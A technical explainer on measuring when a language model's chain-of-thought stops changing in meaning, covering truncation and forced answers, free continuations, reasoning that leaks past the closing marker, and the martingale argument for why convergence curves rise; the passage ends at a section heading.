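# Measuring when a language model's reasoning stops changing in meaning, by forced truncation and embedding comparison

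## What is being measured, and how the method began

Many language models write out their reasoning before they respond. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words, and it is often unclear how much of it affects the response. One way to find out is to cut the trace short at successive points, make the model respond from each cut, and measure how much each response differs in meaning from the one that follows the whole trace. A plot of that difference against the position of the cut is called a convergence curve. Where the curve goes flat, further reasoning no longer changes the meaning of the response.

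No published study appears to use this whole procedure as a standard protocol for open-ended text. Its parts exist separately in work on forcing a model to answer early, resampling its text from the middle, and comparing texts by meaning.

### Tokens, traces and prefixes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. The model then computes the next step from everything written so far. The same question can therefore lead to different traces and responses, and sometimes a single token is enough to cause the difference. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story in which Billy wakes up in a hotel or, after a different draw, in a spaceship.

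Models that reason before responding follow a fixed layout. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) describes it as the question tokens, then reasoning tokens t₁ to tₘ between an opening and a closing marker, then the answer tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) lists the markers, which vary from model to model, but the closing marker always ends the reasoning so that the response can begin.

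A prefix is the part of the trace that remains after a cut, t₁ to tₖ for some k up to m. The cut point is k, though researchers also give it as a number of sentences or as a share of the trace's length. When the model first wrote token k+1, its only input was the question and the tokens up to k. An experimenter can therefore restore the model's position at that moment by feeding the same input back in, as many times as the budget allows.

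The experimenter can then end the reasoning at the cut and make the model respond immediately, which produces a forced answer. Or they can let the model continue reasoning from the prefix and respond when it finishes, which produces a free continuation. The two methods can give very different results, for reasons explained at the end of this section.

### The early-answering experiment

The forced-answer version came first. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produces its answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of resampled reasoning, credits them with introducing truncation curves of this kind.

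They used a 175-billion-parameter model, which its developers had tuned with human feedback to act as an assistant, and eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question they sampled 100 traces, which averaged four sentences, short by present standards. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, replaced the full trace with the resulting prefix, and asked the model for the single most likely answer. Then they counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace.

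Lanham and colleagues summarized each task in one number, the area over the resulting curve. An area of 0 would mean the answer matched the full-trace answer after every cut, including the cut that removed the whole trace. A larger area means answers kept changing as more of the trace was included. The table gives their figures, with the model's accuracy for comparison.

| Task | Kind of question | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
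|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
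| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it did so more than 60% of the time, and agreement with the final answer stayed low until the last two sentences.

If adding further sentences no longer changes the answer, Lanham and colleagues infer that those sentences are probably post-hoc, meaning the model wrote them after the conclusion was inevitable. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, had the model rewrite the rest of the trace, and checked whether the answer changed. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as in the first test.

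A flat curve on an easy task partly reflects questions that the model can answer without reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model was right about 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so the two answers had to agree at least about 92% of the time, whatever the traces contained. The comparison across model sizes fits this explanation, since on seven of the eight tasks a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did.

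The curve also doesn't measure whether the reasoning helps. LogiQA has the second-largest area in the table, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they say they had no independent view of the model's internal process. Researchers still dispute whether a stable answer means the model had already settled on its conclusion internally.

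Traces have grown much longer since. Those in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, which leaves far more room for text that changes nothing. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) report that 41–52% of reasoning tokens across five models come after the model has reached its final answer.

### When there is no answer to match

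Counting matches works for multiple choice because the answers come from a fixed list of labels, such as "(D)". It fails when the model answers in its own words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which an exact comparison treats as three different answers. The problem is worse for advice, plans or essays, because two responses to the same prompt will almost never match word for word. A curve based on exact matches would therefore show almost total disagreement at every cut, even when the model is given the whole trace.

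Researchers have mostly got around this by reducing each response to a label. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) does this with free-text responses. It cuts reasoning traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length, samples responses from each prefix, and records only whether each response refuses the request or complies. These labels are enough to study refusals, but they can't show when the advice inside a compliant response stopped changing. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) formally defines the general idea, with pₖ(a) as the probability of answer a given the question and the first k steps of reasoning, but it also uses a parser to turn every answer into one label from a fixed set.

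Bigelow and colleagues come closest to the full procedure. They resample a model's text from each token onwards and convert each outcome into a vector. For multiple-choice questions, this vector records only the option chosen. They note that open-ended tasks could use any vector that represents meaning, but their experiments use only categorical answers.

The vector here is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this practical on a large scale. With BERT, the language model it started from, finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours, because the model had to run on nearly 50 million pairs. The modified model computes one embedding per sentence, and the same search takes about five seconds. Embeddings also reduce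 the computation needed for a convergence curve. If a researcher samples 50 responses at each of 20 cut points and compares each one with 50 responses from the full trace (invented numbers), there are 50,000 pairs to compare but only 1,050 embeddings to compute.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to see how it works. Take three pieces of advice with invented embeddings:

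- "Take the train": (3, 4)
- "Rail is your best option": (4, 3)
- "Drive": (4, −3)

Each vector has length 5. The similarity between the two rail answers is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, so their vectors point in nearly the same direction even though the answers share no words. The similarity between "Take the train" and "Drive" is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. Similarity depends only on direction, so (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4).

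Long responses are harder to compare than these one-line answers. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model regenerate sentences of a biography, one attempt might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The two sentences differ in meaning even if the model isn't uncertain about any of the facts.

### Three quantities that can settle at different points

"The reasoning has converged" can refer to at least three different measurements, and much confusion comes from running them together.

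The forced answer may have stopped changing, which is what Lanham and colleagues measured. For agents that choose among actions, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines this precisely as commitment, the earliest prefix after which the action the model prefers when forced to act never changes again. The study distinguishes this from textual commitment, where the trace itself settles on an action. It identified a textual commitment in only 753 of 1,276 decisions, so reading the trace cannot replace forcing an answer.

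A model left free to continue reasoning from a given prefix may reach the same conclusion every time. To measure this, the experimenter lets the model finish its reasoning from that prefix many times and compares the final responses. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) does this from every boundary between steps in a trace, using the model that wrote the trace.

New sentences of reasoning may repeat earlier ones. We can measure this from the trace alone, without an answer. Min and colleagues embed each step and compare it with the steps just before it. They trained an embedding model for this purpose, because two steps can share a topic while the second still advances the solution, and two steps in different words can make the same check. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) uses embeddings to compare each step with the final conclusion and finds that the first step is the most similar,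 but this similarity doesn't tell us when the response stopped changing.

The example below, including all its figures, is invented to show how these can differ. Four friends ask whether to take the train or their five-seat car to the coast. A train ticket costs £30, and the car would cost £50 in fuel, £35 in parking and £25 in tolls. The percentages in the table are the share of responses that recommend the car when the reasoning is cut off after the sentence in that row. The last column gives the cosine similarity between that sentence and the closest earlier one.

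| Trace up to and including | Forced answers | Free continuations | Similarity to closest earlier sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 40% | 80% | – |
| 1. The train is £30 and fuel alone is £50, so the train looks cheaper. | 10% | 75% | – |
| 2. But the fare is per person, so I need the full cost for all four. | 35% | 98% | 0.41 |
| 3. Four tickets come to £120. | 45% | 99% | 0.52 |
| 4. Fuel, parking and tolls come to £110. | 97% | 99% | 0.55 |
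| 5. So the car saves £10. | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6. It has five seats, so everyone fits. | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 7. At £110 the car beats the train at £120. | 100% | 100% | 0.92 |
| 8. Driving is £10 cheaper, then. | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |

Free continuations stop changing in meaning after sentence 2, which sets up a sum without giving its result. The prices in the question already determine that result. Forced answers stop changing only after sentence 4, when both totals have been written. The trace starts to repeat itself at sentence 7.

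Sentence 6 does not change the recommendation, so both percentages stay the same, but a response written after it may well mention that everyone fits in the car. Comparing embeddings can detect this change, which counting recommendations misses, so a curve based on meaning may flatten later than one based on labels.

Bogdan and colleagues found a real example of the gap between forced answers and continuations. They asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning first leads toward 20, which is wrong, but at sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer of 19. When they had the model continue from each prefix, 100 times per sentence, accuracy fell between sentences 6 and 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers didn't show this rise, because at that point the model has started the right calculation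 but doesn't yet have a result to use in an immediate answer.

The reverse can also happen, with forced answers settling too soon. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that stops a model once its successive forced answers agree. When the rule was allowed to stop the model as early as possible, the agreed answer was correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model ran to completion. The study also tried two wordings of the request for an answer on the same prefixes, and early in the trace the wording affected the model's answer.

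## Cutting the reasoning and forcing an answer

The forced-answer measurement takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save the prompt, the sampling settings, the trace and the response.
2. Choose the cut points.
3. For each cut, rebuild the model's input from the original prompt, the marker that opens the reasoning, and the trace up to the cut.
4. End the reasoning, usually by inserting the closing marker.
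5. Let the model respond, repeat this as often as the budget allows, and save each response with its length and whether it finished.

The full trace should also go through steps 3 to 5. Comparing forced responses with the model's original, unforced response would make any effect of forcing look like an effect of the cut.

Step 3 is easy to get slightly wrong because a model reads text as numbered tokens, and the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. For example, a trace might contain "120" as the two tokens "1" and "20". If the experimenter saves only the text, the software may turn "120" into a single token, and the model then continues from tokens it didn't generate. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, avoid this by storing the token numbers and cutting that list directly.

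The experimenter also needs to see the raw trace and to give the model an unfinished one. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, allow both, because the experimenter runs the model. Proprietary services are more restrictive. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) could vary the written instructions for all six models they tested, but they supplied the opening words of the response only to three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not to GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3-Flash. A provider's summary of the reasoning can't replace the trace, because the model didn't use the summary to produce its response. Access rules differ between providers and change with new versions, so anyone planning such an experiment should first check the developer's documentation for both kinds of access.

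### Where to cut

Lanham and colleagues cut after every sentence, which took little compute because their traces were short. The table shows how much compute different rules would take on a trace of average length from Bogdan and colleagues' study, assuming 50 responses of 300 tokens at each cut (invented numbers).

| Where the cuts fall | Number of cuts | Tokens to generate |
|---|---|---|
| After every token | 4,200 | 63 million |
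| After every sentence | 144 | 2.2 million |
| At the 32 tokens where the model was least certain | 32 | 480,000 |
| Every 5% of the length | 20 | 300,000 |
| Every 256 tokens | 16 | 240,000 |
| At 25%, 50% and 75% of the cumulative log-probability | 3 | 45,000 |

Cutting traces at percentages of their length makes it possible to average over traces of very different lengths, but the 50% cut may fall after 300 tokens in one trace and 3,000 in another. Cutting at fixed token counts keeps the amount of reasoning constant at each cut, but short traces end before the later cuts. When Carlon and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 18.7% of the traces were still running at 8,192 tokens. An average over those traces alone would describe an unusual set of questions. Carlon and colleagues therefore keep finished traces in the average, using their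 final answers, and report the share still running at each cut.

Two other rules use the probabilities that the model assigned while writing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in order and cut where the running total reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of the final total. If ℓⱼ is the log-probability of token j, the cut for a share α is the first position i at which

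|ℓ₁ + … + ℓᵢ| ≥ α |ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ|

The absolute values are needed because log-probabilities are negative. Without the absolute values, as in the formula that Lu and colleagues print, the first token would usually meet the condition. A token with probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the total, while an improbable one adds a lot. As an invented example, suppose the first 60 tokens of a 100-token trace restate the question and contribute 10% of the total, and the other 40 contribute 90%, spread evenly. A cut at half the length falls at token 50, inside the restatement, while a cut at half the total log-probability falls at about token 78.

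Lu and colleagues then had a different model continue from the prefix. Gemma-3-4B alone solved 68% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. When it wrote the first three quarters of the trace and the smaller Gemma-3-1B continued from there, the pair solved 55%. The lower figure reflects both the weaker model and whatever the prefix lacked. The same model therefore has to write both the trace and the responses used for a convergence curve.

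Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, compare cuts by share of length with cuts at tokens of high entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 97% to 3% split gives about 0.2 bits. Yang and colleagues take the 32 positions with the highest entropy in a response, pick one at random, and have the model generate again from there. They use these cuts to train models, so their scores can't be used to judge which rule measures convergence better. In their tally of the tokens at each cut, high-entropy cuts tend to fall at words that open a sentence, such as "So", "Since" and "Therefore". Cuts by length often fall at numbers, operators and pieces of formulas, so the continuation can begin in the middle of a computation.

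Sentence 4 of the invented trip example, "Fuel, parking and tolls come to £110", shows why this matters. A cut after "£" leaves a calculation without its result. If a token ends after "£1", a cut there leaves a false total of one pound. Either cut may change the forced answer because the text breaks off mid-sentence, even though the prefix contains no more completed reasoning than it did at the end of sentence 3. A simple fix is to choose cut positions on a grid and move each one forward to the next sentence boundary.

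A coarse grid can also hide abrupt changes, because a single token can change the outcome, often the one where the trace first commits to a fact or an option. Suppose the share of responses recommending the car is 30% at token 400 and 80% at token 500. The curve looks like a gradual rise, but one token may have caused all of it. Repeatedly halving the interval finds that token in about seven more cuts, provided there was only one jump. If the share rose and fell back between two neighbouring cuts, the grid misses the change. It therefore makes sense to start with a coarse grid, add cuts wherever the curve moves, and spot-check a few of the flat stretches.

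### Ways to force a response

Inserting the closing marker is the least forceful way to end the reasoning. The experimenter can strengthen it by adding a sentence before the marker to introduce the final answer, telling the model to answer without reasoning, or prefilling the start of the response with words such as "The answer is", which the model must then continue.

*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these on identical cut traces from R1-Distill-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The comparison used four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The middle column gives the share of responses in which the model later wrote its own closing marker, a sign that it had kept reasoning.

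| What the experimenter inserts | Closing marker reappears | Mean response length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing marker alone | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| Closing marker twice | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
| Announcing sentence, then the marker | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| Marker, then an opened answer box | 1.6% | 136 | 74.2% |

With the announcing sentence, the marker almost never reappeared, and the model could still choose the form of its response. The answer box produced much shorter responses, but it only suits questions whose answer fits in a box.

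Lei and colleagues tested an instruction to give the final answer directly, without any reasoning, and a prefilled opening, "The answer is", followed by an open answer box. They switched the models' thinking mode off or set it to its minimum, so their results correspond to a cut before the first token. They used yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems without options. A second model judged whether the text before each answer contained a step of inference, and it agreed with five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. The reasoning figures below cover all six models, but the accuracy figures cover only the four that received the prefilled opening.

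| Type of question | Visible reasoning, thinking off | Visible reasoning, with the instruction | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, with the prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Mathematics, no options given | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

An instruction alone is therefore a weak way to force an answer when the model has to produce the answer itself. The question's format explains part of the pattern. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice problems for Qwen3-32B, visible reasoning appeared in 37% of responses to the yes/no version, 87% to the multiple-choice version and 90% to the version with no options.

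The prefilled opening lowered these models' mathematics scores by 51 percentage points, while the opened answer box did not lower R1-Distill-14B's score. The difference is probably due to where the reasoning was cut. Koh and colleagues cut most traces where the model's trial answers were already confident or consistent, and the rest only when the reasoning reached a length limit, so the model had usually done much of its reasoning by then. Lei and colleagues gave the model no reasoning. A strict forcing method should therefore lower the early part of a convergence curve much more than the late part, and may place the convergence point later than a lenient method would. Every cut on a curve, including the full trace, needs the same forcing method, and two curves are comparable only if they use the same one.

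When the opening of the response was prefilled, some of Lei and colleagues' models gave an answer in the box, then reasoned and gave a different one. Others reasoned inside the box. Embedding the whole response would mix the immediate answer with the revised one, so it may be better to compare only the first sentence or to limit the response length.

### Reasoning that continues inside the response

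When a model keeps reasoning after the closing marker, its answer reflects more reasoning than the cut allowed. In the trip example, suppose the experimenter ends the reasoning after sentence 2, but the response adds up the tickets, fuel and parking before recommending the car. The experimenter records this as the result of two sentences of reasoning when the model used five. Forced answers at that cut recommended the car 35% of the time, and free continuations did so 98% of the time. If a third of the forced responses kept reasoning in this way and recommended the car as often as free continuations, the measured figure would be 56% instead of 35%.

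Koh and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran four open-weight models on 2,087 questions and used two early-stopping rules to decide where to insert the closing marker. One rule stops the model at the word "Wait" if it gives a trial answer with more than 95% confidence. The other stops it when three consecutive trial answers, taken every 256 tokens, agree. If a trace reached its length limit before the rule stopped it, they inserted the marker there. Averaged over the five question sets, the closing marker reappeared in 16% of R1-Distill-14B's responses under the first rule and 28% under the second. For QwQ-32B the figures were 34% and 23%, and for Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model they stayed below 3%. When a model ended its reasoning by itself, the marker never reappeared.

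The text before the second marker looks like ordinary reasoning. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, R1-Distill-14B wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker under the first rule and 463 after it. The text before the marker contained "Wait" a median of 22 times, and the text after it didn't contain the word. Across 168 such responses, the length of the text before the marker correlated at 0.67 with the amount of reasoning the cut had removed.

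This last finding means that the error in a convergence curve depends on the cut point. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH problems, the marker rarely reappeared when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but it reappeared about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than nine tenths. Leaks are most common at the left end of the curve, where they make early responses look more like the final ones. As a result, the curve flattens too soon and the model seems to converge earlier than it did. Fixed cut points may well leak more often than Koh and colleagues measured, because a grid also cuts where the model has no answer yet. When the trial answer at the cut was wrong, the marker reappeared more often for all three models they checked.

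Koh and colleagues also tested a possible cause. At each step, a transformer gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which controls how much that token contributes to the next one. They added a constant to the closing marker's score before the model turned scores into weights. Adding 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55. This cut R1-Distill-14B's reappearance rate under the first stopping rule from 16.3% to 3.8%. The same change to the token just before the marker made leaks more frequent, so the effect seems to depend on the marker. A smaller boost lowered QwQ-32B's rate only from 34% to 28%. QwQ-32B also wrote a second marker in 60% of responses when its reasoning block was empty from the start, which Koh and colleagues attribute to a pattern learned in training.

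On the 99 MATH problems where R1-Distill-14B had leaked, suppressing the leak with the stronger attention lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%. Some of the correct answers credited to the shortened trace had therefore come from the reasoning that followed it.

### How to check for leaks

The easiest check is to plot response length against the cut point. In Koh and colleagues' runs, QwQ-32B's responses averaged 636 tokens after a full trace and 4,794 after an empty one. Qwen3-14B's averaged 822 and 2,903. Qwen3-14B almost never wrote a second marker, so counting markers would have missed the problem, which is obvious from the lengths.

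Searching for self-correction words catches more leaks. Koh and colleagues counted every response that contained "Wait". Under the first stopping rule, QwQ-32B produced 513 of these, of which 387 also had a second marker. They conclude that this second marker catches most leaks, which is true for their two leakiest models. But it caught only 27 of 70 for Qwen3-14B and none of 29 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a low count of that marker doesn't prove that the forcing worked.

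Someone also has to read a sample of responses from each cut, particularly for open-ended questions. In a mathematics benchmark, any derivation in the response is suspect. But good advice normally includes reasons, so when a response compares the two totals before recommending the car, the model may be explaining a conclusion it had already reached or still working one out. Responses from the full trace show what normal explanation looks like for the question. Signs of a leak are calculations that aren't in the prefix, reversals, and a recommendation that comes only at the end of a long passage.

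Discarding the leaks also creates a bias, because leaks are more common where the reasoning was incomplete. The responses that remain come disproportionately from cases where the model was nearly done. It is safer to report the leak rate at every cut and draw the curve twice, with and without the leaked responses. If the two curves flatten at different places, the experimenter needs a stronger way to force an answer. Banning the closing marker from the response doesn't help. When Koh and colleagues tried it with R1-Distill-14B, the model went on reasoning without the marker that makes leaks easiest to detect. Mean response length rose from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell to 69%.

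### Do forced answers reflect the reasoning before them?

On multiple-choice questions, Carlon and colleagues avoid leaks entirely by not letting the model write anything. They close the reasoning and read off the probability the model gives to each answer letter as its next token. To validate this method, they applied it to completed traces and compared the result with the answer the model had written. The two agreed in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the setting.

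That result covers only finished traces. The evidence for unfinished traces is less direct, because they have no natural answer to compare with. Carlon and colleagues repeated some comparisons by having the model write out an answer from the cut, and got similar differences. They also scripted traces that reveal the answer early, and the method detected this, with accuracy at 64 tokens rising from 25% to 100%. Control prefixes, such as reasoning taken from another question, gave much lower accuracy than the real ones. An experimenter can adapt the finished-trace test to free text, which has no answer letters to score, by forcing the full trace closed and checking that the responses match those the model gives when it stops by itself.

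With this method, longer prefixes gave better answers on average. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. With complete traces, it scored 76.8%.

In contrast, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that partial reasoning can be worse than none. They measured how many tokens each of four models used on mathematics problems, then limited it to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of problems with truncated reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. At the 10% limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with truncated reasoning and 67% without reasoning. Grok 4.1 showed no such harm and solved 83% at the 10% limit. Su and colleagues suggest that truncated reasoning leaves the model in an inconsistent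 state that misleads it.

Their design can't exclude a simpler explanation, that the models ran out of tokens before answering. They describe no step that closes the reasoning and asks for an answer at the limit, so a model cut off this way would score zero on that problem, however good its partial reasoning was. This would fit the results at the 10% limit, where GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved no problems with truncated reasoning. The comparison condition is uncertain too, because Lei and colleagues found visible reasoning in most mathematics responses even after an instruction to give none. Truncation may still do harm in some cases, as it did in Bogdan and colleagues' binary-digit problem, where the trace passed through a wrong idea before reaching the right one. But showing that it does harm in general would require forcing an answer at every cut and counting missing answers separately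 from wrong ones.

Comparing curves from two settings of one model requires the same care. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. For each completed low- or medium-effort trace, Carlon and colleagues cut the high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. The lower settings were ahead by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points, but this doesn't show that they reason more efficiently, because their traces had finished by then and most of the high-effort ones had not. When traces were cut at a fixed 512 tokens, most of the lead came from pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished. In pairs where neither trace had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions.

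An instruction to be concise and give a usable answer early had a different effect on Qwen3-14B. It raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 3.8 points at 512 tokens, and by 2.7 points among pairs where neither trace had finished, so the unfinished reasoning was itself more useful. A plot of accuracy against length would show an early lead in both experiments. The experimenter has to record whether each trace was still running at every cut to distinguish the two effects.

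## Sampling: an answer now or more reasoning

An experimenter needs forced answers to find out whether a user would have received the same advice from half the reasoning, and free continuations to find out when that advice became likely or certain, given how the model normally reasons.

Deciding whether to stop requires sampling both forced answers and free continuations. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, describe two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. An answer forced now would be correct 75% of the time in one trace and 25% of the time in the other. Stopping would therefore raise accuracy in the first trace and lower it in the second, but free continuations alone can't distinguish the two because they are correct 50% of the time in both.

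A flat curve from free continuations doesn't mean the model could skip the remaining reasoning. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next step may be a long multiplication that the model always gets right but still has to do.

### Why free continuations must converge

Suppose that 60% of free continuations from some cut recommend driving and 40% recommend the train (all numbers in this example are invented). The model's next sentence can go two ways, equally often. After one version, 90% of continuations recommend driving, and after the other, 30% do. The average of 90% and 30% is 60%, and it has to be, because every continuation from the first cut passes through one of these two sentences. In general, if pₖ(a) is the probability of ending with answer a after k sentences, and s is a possible next sentence, then

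pₖ(a) = Σ P(s | prefix) × pₖ₊₁(a | prefix and s)

where the sum runs over all possible next sentences. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale.

Now compare the continuations with the answer that the original trace reached. The same model wrote the original trace from the same prefix, so its answer is one more draw from the same distribution. The probability that a new continuation agrees with it is the probability that two independent draws match:

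expected agreement = Σ pₖ(a)²

At the first cut, expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. After the next sentence, it is either 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 or 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, which average to 0.70. Expected agreement rises by 18 percentage points, although the average share recommending driving is still 60%.

This happens because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of their average. The difference is the variance, which is 0.09 each for driving and the train, adding up to the increase of 0.18. Expected agreement therefore can't fall from one cut to the next, and it stays level only if the next sentence never changes the probabilities.

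We therefore learn about the model from when the average curve rises, not from the fact that it rises. If a model wrote irrelevant sentences and then chose between two answers by a coin flip in its last sentence, agreement would be 50% until that sentence and then jump to 100%. If it made the same choice in its first sentence, agreement would rise to 100% there and stay at that level.

The proof depends on several conditions:

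- The continuations must be on-policy, with the same model, sampling settings and limit on total length. Bachmann and colleagues subtract the length of the prefix from their 32,000-token limit, so that continuations from late cuts don't get extra room.
- Traces that have already finished must stay in the average.
- The position of a cut can't depend on how the trace later turned out. Cuts after a fixed number of tokens or sentences meet this condition, but cuts at a share of the final length don't. The halfway point of a trace depends on when that trace ended, and a new continuation may end much sooner or later. An average curve with percentage cuts can therefore dip even without sampling error.

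### The same result for embeddings

The argument also works for open-ended text. Let y be the embedding of the response that followed the original trace, and y′ the embedding of a response from a new continuation. If both have length 1, their cosine similarity is simply y · y′. Given the prefix, they are independent draws with the same mean mₖ, so

E[y · y′] = mₖ · mₖ = |mₖ|²

Here mₖ is the average embedding of all the responses the model might give from that prefix. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the average has a length close to 1. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel and the average is shorter. Like the probabilities above, mₖ equals the expected value of mₖ₊₁, which gives

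E[|mₖ₊₁|²] = |mₖ|² + E[|mₖ₊₁ − mₖ|²]

The last term can't be negative, so expected similarity can't fall.

The invented embeddings from the first section show this in two dimensions. Scaled to length 1, "Drive" is (0.8, −0.6) and "Take the train" is (0.6, 0.8). If 60% of responses recommend driving, the mean embedding is (0.72, −0.04), and its squared length is 0.52. This matches the expected agreement above because the two embeddings are at right angles. With real responses, two different answers usually have some similarity, so the curve starts higher.

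The similarity also ends below 1, because sampling alone makes two responses to the same full trace differ (the noise floor). Comparing continuations with many responses from the full trace, instead of only the original one, gives the same expected similarity with less random error.

### Success probability along a trace

Bachmann and colleagues measure the potential of a prefix, which they define as the share of free continuations that reach the correct answer. They estimate it from 128 samples at each cut and prove that its average over traces that end correctly can't fall from one token to the next.

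They interpret this as reasoning accumulating evidence for the solution, but the proof applies equally to wrong answers. Suppose driving is the correct answer in the example above. Of the traces that end with driving, 75% passed through the sentence that raised its probability to 90%, and 25% passed through the other sentence. The average probability of driving among these traces therefore rises from 60% to 75%. Among traces that end with the train, the average probability of the train also rises, from 40% to 62.5%. Both increases result from selecting traces by their final answer, and over all traces the average probability of the correct answer stays at 60%.

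An individual trace can also become less likely to succeed. Bachmann and colleagues computed curves of 20 points for correct traces on AIME 2024, excluding questions the model always solved. The table gives the share of traces with each feature.

| Model | No drop over 10 points between neighbouring cuts | A fall of at least 30 points | A rise of at least 40 points in one step | Below 5% just before the end |
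|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

The first column probably exaggerates how erratic the traces are. If the true success rate is 50% and each estimate uses 128 samples, the second of two estimates will be more than 10 points lower than the first about 5% of the time. A flat curve at 50% would have 19 chances to show such a drop, so it would fail the test more often than not. Noise is smaller when success is very likely or very unlikely. Falls of 30 points are too large to be noise, and Bachmann and colleagues trace many of them to approaches that looked promising but didn't work out.

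The last two columns report findings about timing, which the proof doesn't determine. In many traces, a single step out of 20 accounts for a large part of the progress. In others, the model was still unlikely to succeed just before it gave the correct answer, and Bachmann and colleagues conclude that it mostly guessed. In one such trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long derivation and then gave the correct answer, 80, which didn't follow from the derivation.

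They also define stability, the share of continuations that agree with the trace's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This is a convergence curve for answers with fixed labels. In the examples they plot, wrong answers settle about as early as correct ones.

### Forced answers can get better or worse

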